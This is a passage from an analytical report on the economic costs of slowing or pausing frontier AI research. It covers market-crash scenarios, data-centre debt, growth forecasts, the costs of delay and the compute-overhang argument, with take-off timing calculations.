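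In the FRB/US model, rises and falls have almost symmetrical effects, so ending the boom would undo these gains, but faster. If the data-centre boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. An economy growing at about 2% a year would keep growing, and Furman describes this result as "nothing resembling a recession".

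Simpler estimates also suggest a modest effect. Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global compared spending with its 2011–2022 trend and calculated that the extra spending made American GDP about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that official statistics probably miss some investment by the five biggest data-centre builders, and that counting all of it would put GDP about 0.6% above its level without the boom. Companies have spent much more since these 2025 estimates, but both figures are far below what the headlines suggest.

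Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact*, recommends Furman's analysis to anyone who wants to see how the parts of the economy affect one another. Furman stresses that it is only one model. On the methods page of *What If?*, he warns that FRB/US tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated its equations using data from calm periods. The model also handles the financial system poorly. Its estimate of what the buildout has added is therefore more reliable than its estimate of what a crash would do, because a crash would spread through the parts of the economy that the model represents worst.

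### If share prices fell

Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Many households own shares in them directly or through funds, so a fall in their share prices would reduce the wealth of people outside the AI industry too.

In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn argues that losing AI investment and the imports that go with it would barely change American GDP if the two have similar knock-on effects. Lower share prices would do more harm, because people spend less when they feel poorer. Chinn cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that each extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by 2.7 cents, and that stock gains produced about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025. On that estimate, a $3 trillion loss would cut spending by about $80 billion, or a quarter of a percent of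 GDP. Consumption had grown by 2.5% over the previous year, so Chinn concludes that the economy would probably keep growing. He adds that a disorderly fall would reduce spending further by creating uncertainty.

A much larger fall in share prices would still leave some growth. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens considers a drop from 40 times company earnings to 30, which would cost households about $10 trillion. If households cut their spending by 2% of that loss, spending would fall by $200 billion, or roughly 0.65% of GDP. Bivens adds that the fall in prices might take more than a year, which would spread out the damage.

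EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the consultancy also expects slower growth without a recession, provided demand for AI services stays firm. Stephen Brown, an economist at the firm, points out that data centres take a long time to build, so work under way could continue after companies cancelled later projects. Technology companies have also hired few people during the boom, which limits the jobs at risk. Brown's colleague Neil Shearing estimates that a pullback would reduce American growth by about 0.3 percentage points and expects Taiwan and Korea, which supply much of the equipment, to suffer more.

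Capital Economics forecasts slower growth in AI investment in 2027 and a fall in 2028. A government that slowed AI in 2028 might get the blame for a downturn in investment that was coming anyway. The slowdown could also make the downturn worse if investors were already nervous.

### The debt behind the data centres

Borrowing could turn a moderate loss into a serious one. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American data centres will require investment of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country spent in its canal, railway or telecommunications booms. The five biggest builders, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, spent about $97 billion on all capital projects in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined cash flow from operations for the first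 time.

Companies fill the gap with bonds, leases, joint ventures and loans to separate firms that own the data centres. A technology company can then report little debt of its own while the firm that owns the building has borrowed heavily. The lenders depend on rent from a few tenants, and on chips that may lose value quickly as better ones appear. If one large tenant stopped paying, several lenders could lose money at once, and outsiders might not know which ones.

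According to EconoTimes, the IMF warned in October 2026 that assets linked to AI could suffer if AI investment or profits weakened. Brown lists tighter financing as a separate risk to AI investment.

Shearing is less worried, partly because bank debt plays a smaller role in the AI boom than it did in the housing crisis of the mid-2000s. The comparison is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance if much of the debt is hard to see. None of the forecasts of a mild slowdown describes in detail what would happen if lenders panicked.

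### A research limit compared with a crash

All of these forecasts concern a collapse in AI investment, which a government limit on frontier research would not necessarily cause. In a crash, investors decide that AI will earn less than they hoped, so companies cancel data centres and lenders demand their money back. Under a research limit, AI companies would keep earning money from their existing models and paying rent on their data centres. They could also use some of the chips freed from research for inference.

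Demand for AI services could thus stay firm under a research limit, as Capital Economics' forecast requires. That would be much less likely if customers were waiting for better models before buying more. Investors could still lose heavily, because share prices depend on the profits they expect from future models and can collapse even while a company's income holds steady.

The effect on share prices would depend largely on how much the limit surprised investors. A sudden halt could force them to revise their expectations in a day. A limit that still allowed faster progress than today's would disappoint only those who had expected even faster progress. A government could also announce the rules well in advance to give lenders and builders time to change their plans.

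### What might a two-year pause cost investors?

The most detailed estimate comes from Bayesian Investor, the blog of an investor who owns AI-related shares and wanted to know how a pause would affect them. The investor models a drastic two-year international pause, starting in 2028, that slows advances in AI capabilities to a fifth of their normal speed. In the central case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, drops by 27.8% immediately and is still 17.6% lower after a year. Frontier AI companies lose 69% of their value at first, chip companies 56% and the big cloud companies 34%. Companies outside AI lose 12% but recover almost completely within a year.

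Those losses occur even though customers keep buying AI. The blog assumes that spending on training falls by 90%, while cheaper compute leads people to use existing models more. AI revenue falls by only 2% in 2028, to $911 billion, but without the pause it would have grown by 63%. Share prices fall mainly because investors no longer expect that growth.

The immediate loss is about $20 trillion. If American households bore all of it and cut their spending by 2 to 2.7 cents per dollar lost, as in the estimates Bivens and Chinn use, the economy would lose $400–540 billion a year. That is 1.2–1.6% of today's GDP, enough to wipe out most of a normal year's growth if it came at once. If some lenders also panicked, it could cause a recession. The real effect would probably be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares, households adjust gradually and prices partly recover in the model. In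 the blog's projections, interest rates are also lower with a pause, at about 7% in 2029 instead of 11%.

The loss depends heavily on how much investors expect from AI before the pause. The blog assumes that by 2028 they would expect economic growth to climb to 30% a year by 2040 if nobody restricted AI. Few investors expect anything like that today, so a pause now would remove less expected growth from prices. Changing the assumptions about how important AI is to the economy and how much its value depends on new training runs moves the immediate fall from 18.9% to 35.9%. The length of the pause matters much less, probably because investors in the model expect progress to remain restricted afterwards. The loss is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause.

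The blog's author calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary, and one result is plainly wrong. The model puts the AI sector's loss at about $840 trillion, more than eleven times the value it assigns to the entire S&P 500. The separate sector losses add up to the $20 trillion total, so the mistake may not affect the main estimate, but it suggests the code needs more checking. A strict and sudden pause could plausibly cause a large fall in AI shares. But the figure of 27.8% is little more than one investor's guess, and it applies to a market that has already priced in a boom far greater than today's.

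## How much future growth would a slowdown give up?

Even without causing a recession, a slowdown could leave people poorer than they would otherwise have been, because better AI would have helped them produce more. The loss depends on how fast the economy would grow without better AI and how much growth better AI would add. Forecasters broadly agree on the first but disagree enormously on the second.

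### Growth without better AI

The American economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2000 to 2024. The Conference Board, a business research group, expects 1.9% a year from 2025 to 2039, according to Axios' *The U.S. economy is slowing, but AI might stem the tide* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the economy's capacity to grow by 2.1% a year until 2030 and by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026) projects that growth will fall from 2.2% this year to 1.1% in 2056.

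Ageing explains much of the decline. CBO expects deaths to exceed births in the United States from 2030, and the population to grow only through immigration after that. The Conference Board also blames stricter immigration policy and pressure on government budgets.

Whether an economy stagnates depends on output per person, which slower population growth doesn't necessarily reduce. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that annual population growth will fall from 0.47% to 0.08%, so its forecasts imply that output per person will grow by about 1.7% this year and 1.0% in 2056. Growth of 1.0% a year is slow, but it isn't stagnation, because it doubles output per person in about 70 years.

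These forecasts already include some help from AI. CBO lists the adoption of generative AI among the things that support growth in 2027 and 2028. In *Economic Outlook*, a Conference Board presentation, McLaughlin (2026) also expects AI to raise productivity. But removing AI altogether changes them little. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), puts growth without AI at 2.0% in 2030. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sytsma, 2025), puts it at an average of 1.8% a year until 2045.

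A better argument for stagnation concerns the more distant future. In the long run, output per person grows because people find new ideas, and new ideas are getting harder to find. On the no-AI path of Korinek and colleagues, productivity grows by 1% a year only because research spending rises 2.8% a year faster than GDP. Research spending was 3.5% of GDP in 2024, and at that rate it would reach about 14% in fifty years. The share can't rise for ever. If it levelled off and the population stopped growing, growth in output per person would gradually fall towards zero. Sytsma's model without AI reaches the same result, with the economy eventually growing no faster than its workforce. AI that could do research could prevent this, because the number of AI researchers doesn't depend on human population growth.

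The raw figures may overstate how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. Sytsma cites work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the measured fall in research productivity to a decline in the average researcher's ability as the profession expanded.

This is an argument against giving up advanced AI permanently. Growth would take many decades to fade, and in Sytsma's baseline productivity still grows by 1.1% a year over the next twenty years. A slowdown of two years, or even ten, would end long before growth faded.

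### What forecasters expect AI to add

Most economists expect AI to make a modest difference to growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI and AI policy, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, about half a percentage point above official forecasts. Economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and expected growth of 3.5% a year if that happened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the extra percentage point would make the economy 25% larger by 2050.

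The survey closed in February 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier rate. Rapid progress is probably more than 14% likely now. But the economists' answers suggest that they would raise their growth forecast by only about a percentage point even if they were certain of rapid progress. They expected companies to take years to adopt AI, as they did with electricity and computers, and they expected shortages of power and chips. They were also far from sure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 after rapid progress.

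Korinek and colleagues instead calculate growth under different assumptions about what share of the economy's tasks AI can do, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how much more productive it makes them. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4% of all tasks by 2030 and raises productivity on them by about 35%, and the economy grows 2.4% that year. In the substantial scenario, it affects 12% of tasks and raises productivity on them by 57%, and growth is 5.4%. In the extreme scenario, it affects 30% of tasks and more than doubles productivity on them, and growth is 15.4%. For comparison, growth reached 4.7% in the best year of the dot-com boom.

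Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and most of the feedback from AI research into better AI, so it could underestimate growth. It also leaves out financial crises and catastrophes, which could make growth much lower.

Sytsma compares a world in which AI remains a tool that helps people with one in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers and make copies of themselves. Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, growth to 2045 averages 2.0% a year with tools and 5.8% with agents. By 2045, the economy with agents is on average 3.55 times as large as the one with tools. A few simulations with explosive growth raise that average. The median difference in growth is 2.6 percentage points a year, which would make the economy with agents about 1.65 times as large.

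The tool world is closer to a permanent ban on advanced agents than to a slowdown. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that workers move easily to new jobs, so the estimates show what agents could add if everything went well.

Investors appear to expect more growth from AI than economists do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from the capital spending of five large technology companies, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. They calculate that for this spending to break even, the AI sector's productivity must rise about 2.7-fold, which would add 5% to GDP by 2030. They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. One more jump would bring the total gain to about 20% of GDP, and two would bring it to 58%.

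The 2.7-fold figure comes from data, though it assumes that the companies' spending is well judged. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or that each company could be building for a market that only one of them can win. They chose the 50% chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than estimating them.

They infer their long-run growth rate of about 7% from the low dividends that investors accept on American shares, reasoning that investors must expect dividends to grow quickly. But the calculation ignores the cash that companies return by buying back their own shares, so it probably overstates expected growth. The 7% also describes the AI sector, and the whole economy would grow that fast only once AI made up nearly all of it.

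| Forecast | Assumption about AI | Annual growth | Effect on the size of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Whatever respondents expect | 2.5% | Not estimated |
| Karger and colleagues | Rapid progress by 2030 | 3.5% | 25% larger in 2050 than at 2.5% growth |
| Korinek and colleagues | Modest change | 2.4% in 2030 | 1.6% larger in 2030 than without AI |
| Korinek and colleagues | Substantial change | 5.4% in 2030 | 8.3% larger |
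| Korinek and colleagues | Extreme change | 15.4% in 2030 | 32.4% larger |
| Sytsma | Tools only | 2.0% to 2045 | 3% larger in 2045 than without AI |
| Sytsma | Autonomous agents | 5.8% to 2045 (median 4.6%) | 3.7 times as large |
| Wachter and Wachter | No further jump, one, or two | 0.8, 2.8 or 8.3 points from AI, 2024–2030 | 5%, 20% or 58% larger by 2030 |

### Why the forecasts differ so much

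Other published forecasts cover an even wider range. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates that AI will add from 0.07 to 30 percentage points to annual growth.

The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of tasks AI could profitably automate by the savings on each. He estimated that about 20% of American tasks are exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI saves 27% of the labour cost on each, productivity rises by no more than 0.71% over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but read the evidence on each number more optimistically, and estimated that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Over a decade, the two estimates differ about tenfold, though neither assumes superintelligence.

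The highest estimate comes from a model by Epoch AI, in which investors keep investing heavily in compute until AI can do most of the work in the economy. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he doesn't personally expect 30% growth within ten years.

High and low forecasts differ mainly on whether people remain a bottleneck. If AI does a third of the tasks in a hospital, the hospital still needs people for the rest and can't treat many more patients without hiring more staff. If AI can do everything, the economy can add AI workers as fast as it can build chips. Automating research matters most, because new ideas raise productivity everywhere. In Sytsma's simulations, AI agents add little to growth when they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but growth by 2045 is more than 25 percentage points faster when they make up over 90%.

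Cunningham has argued that economists disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different amounts of AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the spread in forecasts remained when everyone assumed the same progress, and found that most of it did. Since economists still disagree about what the same AI systems would do to the economy, a more capable model next year may not bring their forecasts much closer together.

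The economists' caution is reasonable for the next few years because companies adopt technology slowly. It is less convincing if AI can do nearly all work, because every earlier technology left plenty of work that only people could do. No rich country has sustained growth of 10% or more for long, but that record comes from economies in which companies couldn't copy their workers.

### What a two-year delay would cost

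Suppose the economy grows by 2.5% a year without better AI and by 3.5% a year with it. After two years, it is 7.1% larger if there is no delay, but only 5.1% larger if better AI is delayed by two years. Both economies then grow at 3.5%, so the delayed one stays about 2% smaller, a gap of about $650 billion a year in today's American economy. The delay lowers the level of output but not the later growth rate, and the economy keeps growing throughout.

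If better AI would raise growth to 15%, the same delay leaves the economy about 21% smaller than it would be without the delay. The table gives the gap for other cases, again assuming growth of 2.5% during the delay.

| Growth once better AI arrives | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| 15% | 10.9% | 20.6% | 43.7% |

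An economy growing at 15% a year makes up a 21% gap in about 20 months. After a two-year delay, people would therefore reach any given level of income about 20 months later than they would have without the delay. In the 3.5% case, they would reach it about seven months later. The wait can't be longer than the delay itself, provided that growth afterwards follows the course it would have taken.

That condition matters more than the exact growth rates. If a temporary slowdown turned into a permanent limit, the gap would widen every year, as it does between Sytsma's two worlds. If researchers saved up ideas during the delay and used them all afterwards, part of the gap would close. The example also assumes that growth jumps in a single step. If growth instead kept accelerating after better AI arrived, the percentage gap would widen for as long as the acceleration lasted.

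The gap also depends on growth during the delay. Official forecasts are closer to 2% than 2.5%, and at 2% the gap in the mildest case would be about 3% instead of 2%. Pacing would give up less growth than a full halt of the same length, because AI would keep improving and growth could rise part of the way.

Sytsma estimates the value of time differently, by asking what it would be worth for agents to be able to copy themselves a year sooner. The median answer is about 60% of one year's GDP, with a range from 20% to 380%. The calculation moves the entire economy forward by a year, including growth unrelated to AI. Ordinary growth of 1.8% a year would by itself produce a figure of about 20%, so AI accounts for roughly 40 of the 60 percentage points. The estimate also counts output over about two decades, which is why it looks so much larger than the yearly gaps in the table.

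A delay might reduce workers' income much less than it reduces GDP. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI, but total income from work is only 0.5% higher, because wages fall in office and professional jobs and unemployment reaches 11.9%. Income from capital is 81% higher. If AI progress stopped before any of this happened, nearly all of the lost income would be capital owners', at least until 2030. A slower transition would also give displaced workers more time to find other jobs. But if governments taxed the gains from AI and shared them out, everyone would lose some income from a delay.

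A slowdown would give up the most growth if AI is about to become powerful enough to replace most human work. A fast take-off is likely in largely the same scenarios. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, slowing it would cost a percent or two of GDP, and there would be little danger to avert. Slowing it would cost much more if growth is heading for 15%, but superintelligence would then probably be close. So people who oppose a slowdown because they expect AI to transform the economy within a few years should also take the risk of a fast take-off seriously.

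### How much could existing models still add?

Companies could spend years learning to use the AI they already have, even if the most advanced models stopped improving. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, based on Census Bureau survey data. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter and was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

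Many firms that have adopted AI use it for very little. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives believed that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. They expected larger gains to come, especially in finance and highly skilled services.

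The productivity figures show some signs of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the information sector's productivity has risen unusually quickly since generative AI appeared, and much faster than productivity in the economy as a whole. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, concluded in March 2026 that the national figures had begun to show AI's effects too, after a large upward revision. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve disagree, because the national improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. The information sector's gains fit both views, because one sector can improve quickly without moving the national average much.

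Software shows why a more capable tool may not produce much more of what customers want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, according to a September 2026 report from MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. Companies could reorganise that work to get more out of today's models without waiting for better ones.

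Korinek and colleagues put the share of tasks that AI could affect in mid-2026 at 14%, and they assume that people use it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks. AI is therefore involved in about 1.4% of the economy's work. If AI got no better but people came to use it for 60% of the work in those tasks, as in the extreme scenario, it would be involved in 8.4% of the economy's work. That is about twice the share in the modest scenario, where AI adds 1.6% to GDP. Scaling up that gain in proportion gives a rough estimate of a little over 3% of GDP in total, most of which has yet to arrive.

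If adoption took ten years, existing models would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. The true figure could well be higher, because the 14% is based on how people used AI in late 2025 and leaves out tasks for which they had barely tried it. Models have also improved since then. The gain is similar in Sytsma's AI tools scenario, where the economy is 3% larger in 2045 than it would be without AI, even though the tools keep improving.

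If better AI would add only one percentage point to growth, spreading existing AI could therefore replace much of the growth lost to a slowdown, but it could not come close to replacing growth of 15%. Companies would also adopt AI during a boom, so this adoption is not a benefit of slowing down. It only means that some progress would continue during a slowdown.

Adoption might also slow if AI models stopped improving. Some companies are probably waiting for models that make fewer mistakes, and better agents could take over the checking that now slows programmers down. But a company may be more willing to rebuild its operations around AI if it knows the model won't be out of date in six months. Judging by earlier technologies, the remaining gains will take time either way. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, according to Aghion and Bunel, whose work Cunningham summarises.

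### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people sell, so it misses much of what they get from AI at home. Someone who uses a chatbot to understand a tenancy agreement may save a lawyer's fee, and GDP may even fall as a result. Korinek and colleagues therefore leave such benefits out of their scenarios. Most of these benefits would survive a slowdown, because people would keep the models they already use.

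Delayed medical advances are a much more serious loss. Amodei has suggested that AI could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. If AI made medicine advance ten times as fast as it does now, a two-year halt would leave it behind by 18 years of progress at today's pace. Researchers would make up that ground in less than two years once AI progress resumed. But that would be too late for patients who had died in the meantime, whereas most people whose incomes rose later than expected would still be alive to benefit.

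Suppose better AI would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a slowdown delays the treatment by two years, 200,000 people die who would have lived. Clinical trials do not reduce that number, although people often cite them as a reason to expect little from AI in medicine. Trials delay the first benefits with or without a slowdown, and a drug discovered two years later also finishes its trials two years later.

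The loss would be smaller if scientists could find the treatment with existing AI, or if it would have had to wait for a trial anyway. If AI produced thousands of promising drugs, there would soon be too few hospitals and volunteers to test them, and little would be lost by pausing discovery until the backlog had cleared. Sytsma makes a related point about science in general, that even superintelligent researchers may have to wait for real-world experiments.

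The loss from a slowdown also depends heavily on whether medicine needs the most capable general models. Carollo and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of AI that already speeds up research. AlphaFold is a specialised system, so a limit on frontier models need not restrict it. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that controllable tools of this kind could transform health care without the dangers of more general AI. The independent writer Gwern replies that autonomous agents will outperform tools at most tasks.

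Both could be right. Specialised tools can speed up steps that scientists already know how to define, such as predicting whether a molecule will bind to a protein. Working out what causes a poorly understood disease is more open-ended, and a general AI researcher might be far better at it than specialised tools. Patients with such diseases would probably lose the most from a slowdown, and none of the growth forecasts counts their lives.

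## Could slowing now make take-off faster later?

A pause might delay AI progress, but faster progress afterwards could undo some of that delay. If companies stop improving their models while factories keep making chips, the companies will have far more chips when the pause ends than when it began. They could then make progress in months that would otherwise have taken a year or more. Some opponents of a pause therefore argue that it would make AI more dangerous.

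### How an overhang builds up

If a government or an international agreement stopped frontier research, the argument goes, factories would still produce chips and scientists would still have ideas. Once the limit expired, or a government repealed it or somebody broke it, developers would use everything that had accumulated at once, and AI would improve much faster than it did before. This accumulated potential is called an overhang, and it can consist of hardware, algorithms or money.

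Hardware is the simplest case. During the pause, a company can use its chips to serve customers, then move them to research when the limit ends. Shifting chips from research to inference does little economic harm, but it leaves them easily available to researchers later.

Algorithmic ideas can also accumulate during a slowdown. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how much compute past innovations needed and how many of them researchers could still have made under a cap on compute. It concludes that such a cap alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap might also push researchers towards more efficient methods, some of which would later work well on more chips. Sceptics reply that companies already have strong reasons to look for such methods. Developers also can't be sure that an idea works in a frontier model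 until they train one, so some of the accumulated ideas would prove useless.

Unspent money matters when a company could afford much larger training runs than it has tried. Spending that money takes longer than using spare chips, because the company can't buy chips that nobody has made, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

### What a pause does to an 18-month take-off

The research-speed equation gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose that research compute doubles every six months, the research elasticity is 0.5, and take-off would last 18 months at full speed. Compute then quadruples every year, which by itself doubles the speed of research. If developers pause for a year at the start of take-off, their models don't improve during that year, but the developers resume with four times the compute and do research twice as fast as when they paused.

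The other part of the equation, the productivity of the current model, depends on how good the model is and not on the date. Take-off therefore needs the same total of (research compute)^0.5, added up over time, whenever it happens. If the pause lasts w years, the remaining take-off lasts T years, where

2^T = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1) / 2^w

| Length of pause | Remaining take-off | End of take-off, counted from its start |
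|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | Month 18 |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | Month 20.4 |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | Month 23.2 |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | Month 30.5 |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | Month 39.6 |

Superintelligence always arrives later with a pause, because on any given date developers who had never paused would have just as many chips and better models. But a one-year pause delays the end of take-off by only about five months. Developers spend 12 extra months at the level where they stopped, then get through the later stages in almost seven months less time.

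The result depends on how quickly chips accumulate and how much they help. If compute doubled only once a year, the remaining take-off would last about 14 months after a one-year pause and 10 months after a two-year pause. If compute doubled every six months but the elasticity was 0.7, it would last about 10 months after a one-year pause and 5 months after a two-year pause.

Capping research compute after the pause stops the pause from shortening take-off. If developers resume with the research compute they had when they stopped, and it then grows at the old rate, take-off lasts 18 months again. If they hold research compute at that level throughout take-off, it lasts about 32 months, however long the pause was. Developers can use the rest of their chips to serve customers.

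Such a cap would work without a pause. Take-off would then end in about month 32, close to when it would end with a two-year pause and no cap. The cap would spread progress over the whole period instead of squeezing it all into the last six and a half months, as the pause would. A cap would also do less harm if it failed. If developers abandoned it after a year, the rest of take-off would last about eight months, compared with nine months for the same stretch at full speed.

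As compute grows, the parties to a pause also get less warning of cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a follower, again with an 18-month take-off at full speed. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but only 5.7 months after both sides had kept to the pause for two years.

A pause can reduce total risk even if it makes the later take-off faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that risks catastrophe in every month it spends at a given level of capability. A pause adds months at the level where the company stops, but the extra compute shortens the time it spends at every later level. In the example above, a two-year pause adds 24 months of waiting and later saves 11.5. Total risk falls if the months saved would have been more than about twice as risky as the months of waiting, even if nobody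 learns anything during the pause. If every month is equally risky, total risk rises.

That calculation assumes that speed adds no danger. A company that goes twice as fast spends half as long at each level, so its total risk there rises only if the risk per month more than doubles. Such an increase is quite possible during a take-off, because safety researchers and governments need time to notice a problem and respond. The overhang objection depends on how risk changes with speed, which nobody has measured.

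### Would developers catch up?

Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on AI training leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the limit must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. Second, progress must be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the limit.

Stein-Perlman expects developers to catch up only partly after a pause. They would not jump straight to the level they would have reached without it, but a two-year pause would delay later progress by less than two years. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next one, so a company that skips a generation will probably do the following one less well. Its researchers also miss the help that better AI would have given them. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making chips more expensive, create no overhang of this kind.

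Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of other technologies for cases where progress stopped for some outside reason and then became unusually fast. He found one reasonable match, the land speed record. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get the engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress brought the record close to its old trend before progress stalled again.

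Heninger suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a restricted field, and many don't return. Manufacturers also put less effort into improving a component when its main buyer disappears.

The point about manufacturers is weaker for a pause that covers only AI research. Customers would keep using AI, and their demand would sustain chip production, much as aviation kept jet engines improving while nobody was setting land speed records. A pause that also stopped people from using AI would leave a smaller overhang, but it would do far more economic damage.

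After Heninger published his search, a reader suggested the Washington naval treaty of 1922 as a counterexample. The treaty largely stopped the great powers from building battleships. After it ended in 1936, the United States built ten battleships and 141 aircraft carriers, and the carriers benefited from years of improvements in aircraft. Heninger investigated the case with the help of a naval-history writer. The tonnage figures seemed to show a catch-up in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in any other great power's navy. The figures were also very unreliable, and the United States would have built many ships for the Second World War anyway.

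The search is good evidence against assuming that every pause ends in a jump. It is weaker evidence about AI because, unlike a faster car, better AI helps design its successor. An AI developer that resumed work with more chips could use them to run more AI systems that do research.

International limits may also end more suddenly than domestic ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. An overhang is therefore a greater danger for a deal between rivals than for an ordinary regulation, which tends to stay in force after the reasons for it are gone.

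### Could slower software backfire?

Slowing could also change the mix of chips, money and software behind AI progress. A simple model, written for an earlier debate about pausing AI, treats capability as the sum of spending, chip efficiency and software efficiency. Take-off starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. If software has fallen behind, developers need more money and better chips to reach that level, and more software improvements remain undiscovered when take-off begins. AI researchers can then make those improvements much faster than anyone can build chip factories.

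Larger training runs make the effect stronger because they need larger computers, which can run more copies of the new AI as researchers once training ends. In the model, raising spending towards its limit three times as fast before take-off increases the top speed of take-off from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Without the extra AI researchers, the top speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so all these speeds are absurd as forecasts, and the model's author offers them only as illustrations.

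The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The author chose many of the numbers somewhat arbitrarily and assumed that neither money nor research labour would be a bottleneck during take-off. If companies would reach their maximum spending before take-off anyway, increasing spending earlier would not change take-off's top speed.

The author also tested faster spending rather than a pause, and inferred that a pause would have a similar effect if it mainly slowed software. That inference doesn't apply to a pause on large training runs, which would hold back spending too. The model is a better argument against restricting algorithms while companies build ever larger data centres.

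### Does scaling up early make take-off slower?

OpenAI once used the overhang argument to defend moving quickly. In a 2023 statement, copied in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest future was one in which advanced AI arrived soon and take-off was slow. He thought an early start made a slow take-off more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". If companies already train the largest models they can, they have little room for a sudden jump.

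People who find this view plausible add that coordination may be easier early on, while only a few companies are at the frontier. They also think a month during take-off is worth more than a month before it, because researchers will have powerful models to study by that point. They therefore think it makes sense to give up some time now for a longer take-off.

Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, replied that the argument works only if companies reach their maximum spending before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Once spending reaches that limit, training runs can grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper. If transformative AI arrives while budgets are still rising steeply, spending more now mainly brings its arrival forward, and companies will still have plenty of money left to speed up take-off.

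Budgets are still rising steeply, but the biggest data-centre builders are already spending more than their cash flow, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028. Take-off could therefore begin near the peak in spending, which would make Altman's argument stronger than it looked in 2023.

A weakness in his argument, which Gloor doesn't mention in reply, is that he treats the supply of chips as independent of demand. When companies train bigger models, they order more chips, and manufacturers expand production to meet those orders. Scaling up early may therefore use today's spare chips and still leave the world with many more chips by the time take-off begins.

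### Before or during the automation of research?

The effect of a pause on take-off depends greatly on when the pause happens. The next table shows the effect of a one-year pause at different dates, under the same assumptions as the earlier example. A pause during take-off counts towards the time in take-off.

| Start of the one-year pause | Time in take-off | Delay to the end of take-off |
|---|---|---|
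| No pause | 18 months | None |
| A year before take-off | 14 months | 3 months |
| At the start of take-off | 23 months | 5 months |
| A year into take-off | 27 months | 9 months |

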